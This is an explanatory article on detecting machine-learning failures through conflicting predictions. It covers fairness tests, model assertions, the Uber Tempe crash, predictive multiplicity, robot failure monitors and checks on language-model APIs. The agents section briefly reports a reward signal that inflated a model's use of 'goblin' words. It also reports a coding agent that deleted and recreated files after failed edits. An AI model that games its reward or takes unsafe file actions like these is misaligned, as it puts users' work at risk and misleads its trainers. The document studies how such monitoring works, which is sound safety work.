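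A paired test can miss bias that reaches the model through other inputs. Postcodes, for example, can be highly correlated with ethnicity, according to the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024). If an engineer changes the ethnicity on an application but not the postcode, a model that relies on the postcode will give the same prediction. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would have produced no conflicting predictions.

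Counterfactual fairness is a stricter standard that compares each person with the person they would have been if the protected attribute had been different. The engineer therefore needs a causal model of what else would have changed, such as their address, schooling or income. The result is only as reliable as that model, and people may reasonably disagree about which model is right.

### Which inputs should share an answer?

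In most live data, no two cases are identical, so someone has to decide which ones are similar enough to compare. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment into a condition:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mx and My are the probabilities of each outcome for the two people, and D is the distance between those probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference in the chance of a yes. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and the bank approves the first with probability 0.60, it must approve the second with a probability between 0.55 and 0.65.

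A fixed threshold cannot meet this condition for cases just on either side of it. The outputs for the two stadium masts, 0.21 and 0.19, differ by only 0.02, but the threshold turns them into opposite decisions, which differ by 1. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by making decisions partly at random, which many operators would not accept. An operator who keeps the fixed threshold can at least compare the outputs as well as the decisions. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 for two similar masts are much stronger evidence of a fault than outputs of 0.21 and 0.19.

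A model can satisfy the condition without being accurate. For example, a bank that approved every applicant with the same probability would satisfy it. The researchers therefore look for the decision rule that best serves the bank's goals while satisfying the condition.

The hardest part is choosing the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator could set it. The right measure also depends on the task. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who differ in obvious ways but may have a similar risk of stroke.

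If the measure of similarity is too loose, some pairs will have different right answers, and some conflicts will be correct. If a share m of the pairs have different right answers, the bound falls to (c − m)/2. In the earlier example, if up to 3% of the pairs could need different answers, the 80 conflicts prove only that the error rate is at least 2.5%.

Engineers can avoid this problem when they know that a particular change to the input must not change the answer. In chess, for example, rotating the board does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, on 200,000 such positions. They compared its evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, after seven rotations and reflections of each board. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05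 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Having the program search eight times as many moves reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

The researchers also used a search program to look for positions that caused large conflicts, and it found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. This is a good way to find faults to fix, but engineers cannot use the resulting conflict rate to estimate errors in normal use, because the search selects unusual cases.

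Under some rules, an answer can move in only one direction as an input increases. The later cell controller takes the promised data speed as an input. If the 4G cells cannot guarantee 10 megabits per second without the 5G cell, they cannot guarantee 15 either. An engineer can rerun any live input with a higher promised speed, and if the decision changes from "on" to "off", at least one of the two decisions is wrong. Fluri and colleagues applied a similar rule to bail decisions and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

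### Model assertions

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned such rules into automatic checks on live systems. A model assertion is a short program that examines a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a possible error is. A score of zero means it found no error.

One assertion checks for flicker in video. If an object detector finds a car in one frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the third, it was probably wrong about the second. The program links the boxes around the same object from frame to frame and raises an alarm if the object disappears and returns within a set time. A related assertion checks for objects that appear only briefly.

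Another program compares vehicle detections from a self-driving car's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with pulses of laser light. One model detects vehicles in the camera images, and a second draws boxes around them in the lidar data. The program projects these boxes onto the camera image and counts those with no matching camera detection.

A third program checks a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses it, so the classification should not keep switching. The program raises an alarm if the model changes from one rhythm to another and back again within 30 seconds.

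Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 random alarms from each assertion by hand to see how often the alarms were right.

| What the assertion detects | Alarms with a real model error, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A face in a TV news scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 50 |
| Heart rhythm switches and returns within 30 seconds | 50 |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 50 |
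| Camera and lidar disagree | 49 |
| A vehicle flickers out of the video | 48 |
| A vehicle appears only briefly | 44 |

These precision figures, from 88% to 100%, are good but come from small samples. With 44 correct alarms out of 50, the true precision could be from about 76% to 95%. Precision also doesn't measure how many errors the assertions missed. The only evidence on that comes from a separate test on human labels, in which a commercial service had labelled 469 vehicles in street video and put 32 in the wrong class. An assertion that the same vehicle should keep the same label caught only four of the 32.

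The assertions found errors that monitors that flag low confidence would miss. In the street video, the model was more confident in some of these errors than in 94% of its detections.

An assertion can sometimes supply a likely correction too. If a car is missing from one frame, the program can estimate its position from the frames before and after. Kang and colleagues used such automatic corrections, known as weak labels, to retrain the street-video detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard score out of 100 for finding and classifying objects, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 on video from a different day. The original detector was trained on still photographs, and the researchers did not report retraining it on ordinary frames alone, so some of the gain may have come from training on more footage of that street. The gains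 were smaller for the driving data, from 10.6 to 14.1 mAP, and for heart rhythms, from 70.7% to 72.1% accuracy.

Engineers who tried assertions at a self-driving car developer found it hard to write the rules by hand and to decide which alarms were most serious. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), Kang, Arechiga and colleagues describe a system that learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object, then ranks possible errors by likelihood. When searching for mistakes in human labels, it was up to twice as precise as hand-written assertions and found up to 75% of the errors.

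### How much do sensors and video frames reveal?

Comparing a camera with lidar can reveal a missed object only when at least one of them detects it. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from a public driving dataset. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera found 8.6%, only lidar found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

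The two detectors disagreed on 31.0% of the objects, which on its own proves an average miss rate of at least 15.5%. According to the labels, the real average was 46.7%. The difference is the 31.2% of objects that both detectors missed. These shared misses were most common far from the car, at 58.3% of objects more than 50 metres away compared with 5.2% of those within 10 metres. Better detectors would miss fewer objects, but comparing them would still not reveal the ones they both missed.

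When sensors disagree, the car also has to work out which one to trust. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier ones and comparing each sensor's reading with the prediction. If the camera's reading is much further from the prediction than the radar's, the camera is probably at fault. *RACF* (2026) describes a car that uses lidar to check the distances it estimates from its camera. As the disagreement grows, the car relies more on a corrected estimate.

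Earlier video frames can help correct brief errors but not persistent ones. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps a confirmed object for a short time after the detector loses it. In early tests, keeping objects for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes remained. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) examined cases in which a detector failed to identify hoverflies, often confusing them with bees. Earlier frames could have corrected only 6.25% of these failures, because the detector had hardly ever identified the insect correctly in those frames either.

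### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the system's classifications in the seconds before the impact.

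| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
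| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The system normally used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. But whenever the object's classification changed, the system ignored those positions and treated the object as new. It first detected the woman more than four seconds before it predicted that the car would hit her.

By then the system could not stop the car within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards a mobile phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

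Kang and colleagues mention this crash as an example of the errors model assertions are meant to catch. An assertion that an object should not change class and then change back would have raised an alarm about 4.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres at the speed it was travelling, within the system's braking limits. But braking every time a classification flickered could have caused many unnecessary stops. A warning to the operator would have been less disruptive, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

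Besides switching between classifications, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even when it kept the same classification long enough to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. A check for conflicting predictions would have missed this consistent error if the classification had been stable.

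Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. That version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation does not show how much keeping her earlier positions would have helped on its own.

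The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators, among other factors.

### When equally accurate models disagree

The conflicts discussed so far have mostly come from a single system. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about the same overall accuracy give different answers for the same case. Detectron and D3M use disagreement between models to detect harmful drift, but such disagreement can also show that a decision about a person is arbitrary.

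In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained four types of neural network on five kinds of medical image, with 50 copies of each combination. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

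The 50% figure counts every case in which at least one of the 50 copies dissented, so it is not the rate at which any two copies disagreed. For models whose confidence matches their accuracy, two copies disagree about as often as each one is wrong. If each copy is wrong on 15% of images, two of them will disagree on about 15%. With only two possible answers, both copies would then be wrong on another 7.5%, so comparing them would reveal only half of each copy's errors.

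It is also hard to establish that the models are equally accurate. In 19 of the 20 combinations, a statistical test could not distinguish any copy's accuracy from that of the most accurate one. But in one of the breast-ultrasound groups, measured accuracy varied by as much as 16%. With few test images, some copies may be less accurate without the test detecting it.

A patient's diagnosis should not depend on a random starting value. The same problem arises when one model would approve a loan and an equally accurate one would refuse it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Solon, who call this a "crisis of justifiability". The lender can explain how its model reached the decision, but not why it used that model instead of the other. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring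 how much predictions conflict for each person, to assess how well a system performs for individuals under the EU's AI law.

When models conflict about a person, the deployed model may still be right. A conflict does not prove discrimination either, although conflicts that fall mainly on one group would be a reason to investigate. Some variety between models can help people. If every bank used the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejected would be rejected by all of them.

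More accurate models produce fewer conflicting predictions. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network for breast ultrasound, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and agreement hardly changed.

The researchers recommend running several models together and sending a case to a doctor when too few of them agree. This improved accuracy on the cases the models decided, but gave doctors more work. All 50 copies made the same mistake on some images, however, and this method would treat those wrong diagnoses as the most reliable.

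## How are failures detected when the model chooses actions?

A robot's wrong move changes its next camera image, and a network controller's decision changes the load it measures next, whereas a wrong diagnosis doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. If a gripper stops two centimetres to the left of a cup, the next image may show a position that never occurred in the training data. The policy is more likely to choose badly there, and each bad choice takes the robot further from the situations in its training data, a problem researchers call compounding error.

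### How small errors compound

Many robot policies come from imitation learning, in which an expert demonstrates a task and a model learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. Engineers can test the model on demonstrations it has not seen, but these contain only situations that the expert reached, so the results can be misleading. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a policy with an error rate of ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps.

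To see where the square comes from, suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and every step after that is also a mistake. It will make 4.9 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, almost four times as many. A classifier with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes on 100 separate cases and 0.2 on 200.

Quadratic growth in error is a worst case, and later work has found conditions under which error grows more slowly or faster. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the growth can be linear if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy uses one rule at every step, and training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Robots are harder because their movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions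 are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that for some tasks the error of a simple, smooth policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. In the paper's simulations, policies that chose several actions at a time did better.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, adds the missing situations to the training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the procedure:

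1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these corrections to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineer keeps the version that performs best in validation. If its error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, it adds at most uTε to the expert's total penalty, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and this limit grows linearly with T. When one wrong move drops and breaks the cup, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

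Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., ordinary imitation produced a policy that often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but later ones learned from the expert's corrections how to get free.

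Letting a half-trained policy act is harmless in a game but can be dangerous with a real robot. DAgger can reduce this risk by having the expert make some decisions in early rounds. The repeated rounds may also be avoidable. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's recovery from them. They prove that this keeps the error from growing exponentially if the expert can steady the system after a disturbance.

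### Comparing successive plans

No training method covers every situation, so a deployed robot also needs a monitor. Many recent policies output an action chunk, which is a plan for the next several steps. The robot carries out the first part and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel, one half of which, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), measures how consistent the plans are where they overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives a fuller account.

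If each plan covers 16 steps and the robot carries out eight before planning again, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. STAC compares these two sets of steps.

1. **Sample.** Agia and colleagues tested diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a plan, so the same camera image can lead to different plans. The program therefore samples a batch of plans each time.
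2. **Measure.** The program compares the old and new batches over the overlapping steps, using a statistical distance such as MMD, the drift measure.
3. **Add.** It adds each distance to a running total, so that slight but persistent jitter builds up.
4. **Compare.** It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineer calculates the final totals of some successful runs and chooses a value that, for example, 95% of them stay below.

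STAC tests for conflicting predictions by comparing two plans the policy made for the same future moment. The two plans should usually agree. A check on the changing classifications in the Uber crash would work in much the same way.

### What the threshold guarantees

Setting a threshold from the ranks of past scores is called conformal calibration. The distances are never negative, so the running total never falls. A run raises an alarm only if its final total is above the threshold, so the engineer needs only that total from each run.

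Suppose there are N successful calibration runs, and a new successful run comes from the same source. Its total is equally likely to take any rank among all N + 1. To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below δ, the engineer sets the threshold to the k-th smallest calibration total, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 50 runs and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 49th smallest total. With 19 runs, it is the largest. With ten, it would have to be the 11th smallest, which doesn't exist, so no threshold taken from the data can guarantee 5%. The largest total guarantees only 1/11, or about 9%. Agia used 50 runs for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot.

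The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. If the engineer collects 19 runs and uses the largest total as the threshold, about one set in seven will produce a false alarm rate above 10%.

The new runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that only chance distinguishes them. New objects, a moved camera or a retrained policy can break this condition. Stopping the robot when either of two monitors raises an alarm can double the limit on false alarms. The guarantee applies only to successful runs. The calibration data contain no failures, so the guarantee does not indicate how many failures the monitor will detect.

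### When the policy is steadily wrong

STAC alone misses failures in which a policy sticks to a bad plan. If a robot confidently puts an object in the wrong place, or stops moving, the distance between its successive plans stays small.

Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. OpenAI's GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect that a robot has stalled.

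Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on three simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, closing a box with two mobile robots, and covering an object. In a fourth task, a real robot pushed a chair into place. To cause failures, they changed the objects' sizes or starting positions beyond those in the demonstrations. Sentinel detected over 97% of the failures across these tasks.

The vision-language model helped most when the policy was consistently wrong. In tests designed to produce mainly such failures, STAC alone detected 44% of failures, and STAC combined with the vision-language model detected 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. When box-closing failures were erratic, STAC alone detected 99%, with false alarms on 6% of successful runs. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 100% but false alarms to 13%, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

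With the real chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. STAC alone detected eight. With only ten failures, Sentinel's true detection rate could be as low as about 69%.

### Changes of plan that are not failures

A robot may be able to pass an obstacle safely on either side. At first, half of the sampled plans might go left and half right. Once the robot has moved slightly left, the new plans all go left. STAC measures a large distance between the two batches, although the robot has only chosen one of two safe routes.

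Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, identify this as a weakness of STAC. When they tested STAC on a robot that sorts blocks into boxes, the method's balanced accuracy was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm.

The FIPER monitor measures the entropy of the plans sampled at a single moment. It divides the range of possible positions into bins and counts how many plans fall into each. If 100 plans split evenly between two bins, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If they spread evenly over ten bins, it is ln 10, or 2.30. The score is therefore low when the plans form two clear options and high when they are scattered. Variance would be less useful, because two routes that are far apart can have a larger variance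 than a scattered set of plans.

Another way to allow for legitimate changes is to ignore brief ones. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that robots also change plans during successful runs, and that only persistent replanning suggests failure. Its monitor divides the difference between one old plan and one new plan by the robot's speed. Each new score is 90% of the previous score plus 10% of this result, so a single change of plan loses half its effect after about seven rounds of planning.

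Comparing single plans is also fast enough for real-time use, whereas Seligmann and colleagues had to run STAC on recordings, with 32 samples each time. In their tests, STAC's results depended heavily on the policy. They scored each monitor by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. On a task with blocks, STAC scored 0.84 with one policy and 0.35 with another, while comparing single plans scored 0.95 and 0.92 with the same policies.

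*ActProbe* (2026) also describes a monitor that compares single plans, and it uses the size of the commands as a second signal. The mathematical argument for consistency checks in *Rewind-IL* (2026) assumes that the robot rarely changes its intention within one phase of a task. That assumption is reasonable while a robot is turning a handle, but less so while it is choosing which of three blocks to pick up.

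### Unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle

A robot may also succeed in a scene that looks nothing like its training data. In the box-closing test with unfamiliar boxes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs. Agia tried three monitors that compared image embeddings with those from the calibration runs, and all three raised a false alarm on every successful run. STAC raised false alarms on only 7% of the successful runs, because the policy's plans remained consistent.

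FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the plans vary widely. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, in which engineers train one neural network on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another whose parameters are random and fixed. The two networks' outputs differ more when the scene is unfamiliar. FIPER adds up both measures over a short window of recent steps, so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm.

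Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including the T-shaped block and the chair from the Sentinel experiments. They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 68% for STAC. Its detections came on average 30% of the way through the maximum length of the task, compared with 42% for STAC.

FIPER detected 91% of the failures but also raised false alarms on 35% of the successful runs. It used thresholds that vary over the run and have no conformal guarantee. A version designed to have the guarantee reached the same balanced accuracy, but it detected only 72% of failures and detected them later, at 47% of the maximum length. Its false alarm rate was 16%, above the limits of 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues had set. The test included successes in unfamiliar scenes, which the guarantee does not cover.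 Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train the monitor and set the thresholds, which breaks another condition of the guarantee.

An alarm that requires both signals misses a policy that is confidently wrong in a new scene, because the policy's entropy is low. An alarm triggered by either signal would avoid this. With the same type of threshold, it detected every failure but also raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs.

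STAC's balanced accuracy on the T-shaped block was 71%, compared with over 90% in its original tests, partly because of how Römer and colleagues ran it. They replaced its running total with a window of recent steps and chose settings that favored early alarms. In a separate comparison, the running total was more accurate but much slower. They concluded that the running total detects failed runs mainly because these last longer and have more time to accumulate a high total.

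A more recent comparison favours FIPER by a wider margin, but suggests that results depend heavily on the policy under test. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested both monitors on π0, a general-purpose robot policy, in a standard set of simulated tasks. STAC's balanced accuracy was 58% and FIPER's was 87%. The paper's own monitor predicts how the scene will look after a proposed action and estimates the risk of failure before the robot moves. It matched FIPER's accuracy and raised alarms earlier, at 40% of the run compared with 52%, counting missed failures as 100%. However, it needs failed runs for training, which can be dangerous to collect.

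### Checking the effects of each action

A needle can slip out of a surgical robot's gripper while the policy's plans remain steady. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FoMo-FD, a monitor for such failures that learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a series of commands. It uses four recent images and the next four commands to score how unusual the resulting image is. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds the highest score in 19 successful runs, a threshold that corresponds to a limit of 5% on false alarms.

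One failure monitor was tested on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot system for research. The robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation, and pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt in the real world. The test included 320 failed runs, covering 20 types of failure, and 80 successful ones. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 95.6% of the failures and raised two false alarms. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46.2%, probably because most of the evidence appears near the tip of the instrument.

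The researchers caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open. The wrist-camera monitor detected 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the 90 the policy produced on its own. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use, although detection could be harder still on live tissue and in longer operations.

FoMo-FD detected all 20 failures in which the needle slipped, while a monitor based on the entropy of the plans detected none. Across all failures, the entropy monitor detected 29.4%, and random network distillation with the wrist camera detected 42.2%. These two methods are adapted versions of FIPER's two signals, but Huang and colleagues did not test them together.

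The table compares the three monitors. Their tasks and types of failure were different, so the percentages do not rank them.

| | Sentinel | FIPER | FoMo-FD, wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Changes between successive plans, or poor progress on video | Unfamiliar scenes together with scattered plans | Unexpected results of the robot's commands |
| Successful runs used for calibration, per task | 50 simulated, 10 real | 50 simulated, 10 real | 19 |
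| Failures detected | Over 97% | 91% | 95.6% |
| False alarms on successful runs | 13% closing boxes, 10% pushing the chair | 35% | 2.5% |
| Average time of alarm | 9.6 seconds into a run with the chair | 30% of the maximum length | 0.98 seconds after the failure began |

On the chair data, which both groups used, Sentinel's accuracy was 95% and FIPER's was 96%, so neither has a clear advantage there.

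Only Huang and colleagues measured the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm. Three people identified when the failure started from recordings of half of the failed runs. The average delay ranged from 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera to 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. An alarm one second after the robot drops a needle may be early enough to stop it from continuing without the needle, but would be too late to prevent a sudden tear. FIPER's alarms came early in the run, but without a record of when each failure began, nobody can tell how many came before the robot's first serious mistake.

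## How do the signals work for language models and agents?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random. The same question asked twice may therefore get two differently worded answers that are both right. A summary or a piece of advice has no single right version to compare the output with. An agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. Each of its actions changes the input to the next one, as a robot's movements do.

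Many organisations also rent their model from a provider through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. The provider can change the model without changing its name. It can also change the servers that run the model or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. The answers may then change even though the customer's prompts and software have not.

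### Drift in prompts, answers and agent steps

Engineers can compare embeddings of this month's prompts with those in a reference window, using MMD or a classifier, as they would for images. Simple counts can be easier to act on. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the company's investigation of complaints about Codex, its coding agent. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that the agent performed worse as the number of compactions in a session rose, so this was a harmful covariate shift. Tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so a monitor that tracked only session length would have missed the shift.

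An engineer can compare answers by turning each text into numbers, such as its word count or the share of words with more than six characters. The method in *You've Changed* (2025) collects answers to a set of prompts at two different times and runs a KS test on features like these. If the prompts are identical both times, a difference cannot come from users asking about new subjects, as it can in live traffic.

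A change in how often a model uses a single word can also be informative. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company counted it only because users had complained about the model's tone and a safety researcher had noticed the word. Some months later, engineers broke the mentions down by personality. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

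The engineers then compared outputs for the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that contained the words. This learned-policy bias spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, and GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used the words more than its predecessor did.

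Naveed and colleagues list problems with agents that a good final answer can hide, including loops, unnecessary tool calls and unsafe actions. For example, OpenAI found that Codex sometimes deleted a file and created it again when an edit failed. A test that checked only the end result would miss this, but the user could lose the file if something interrupted the agent between the two steps. To detect such problems, an operator can log the number of steps per task, the tools used, the errors they return and the cost, and compare these with a reference window.

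Some systems retrieve documents before the model answers. Naveed and colleagues advise measuring retrieval and writing separately, because a poor answer could come from missing documents or from misuse of the right ones. They also found that most evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from practitioners' publications and vendors' claims.

### Has the provider changed the model?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The versions were publicly identified as different, and comparing them took thousands of queries. Monitoring an API continuously this way is expensive. DailyBench, a later project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

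A much cheaper test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The program therefore averages each token's log probability over repeated requests, before and after, and calculates

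S = average over all tokens of |mean before − mean after|

A permutation test shows whether S is larger than expected by chance. In tests on open models with slight alterations, such as a few parameters removed or training on a few extra conversations, the method's AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for tracking accuracy on 100 algebra questions. That gap is within the margin of error, but hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

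They then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of those said it regularly makes changes. The count therefore depends on a strict threshold, at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, and could include changes in hardware or software as well as in the model.

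Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, return log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the text. The method depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. But if two tokens are tied, small numerical differences decide between them, and both appear when the prompt is repeated. Even a small change to the model can break the tie and change how often each token appears.

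1. **Search.** The program sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The researchers found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.
2. **Record.** It sends up to five of these prompts 50 times each to measure how often each token appears.
3. **Check.** At each later check it sends each prompt three times and calculates the total variation distance between the old and new proportions.

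If two tokens are evenly tied, three requests will all return the same token a quarter of the time, which gives a distance of 0.5. Otherwise the distance is about 0.17. The average distance is therefore 0.25 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if one of the two tokens disappears. Three requests with one prompt cannot reliably distinguish these cases, so the program averages over the prompts. In the live test, the researchers also counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

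Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. A public log from the provider Together AI directly confirms one case, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability study. But the studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more common.

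A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this using the advertised model's parameters, so the test works only for models that anyone can download. Detecting the switch is difficult because honest providers also alter the text, by choosing a different temperature, penalising repeated words or adding a system prompt.

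The program first runs the advertised model over each returned answer. It adds up the surprisal (negative log probability) of the tokens, subtracts the total that would be typical for that model, and divides by the standard deviation. For example, if an answer's total is 75, the typical total is 60 and the standard deviation is 5, the answer scores 3. The program then picks the single temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

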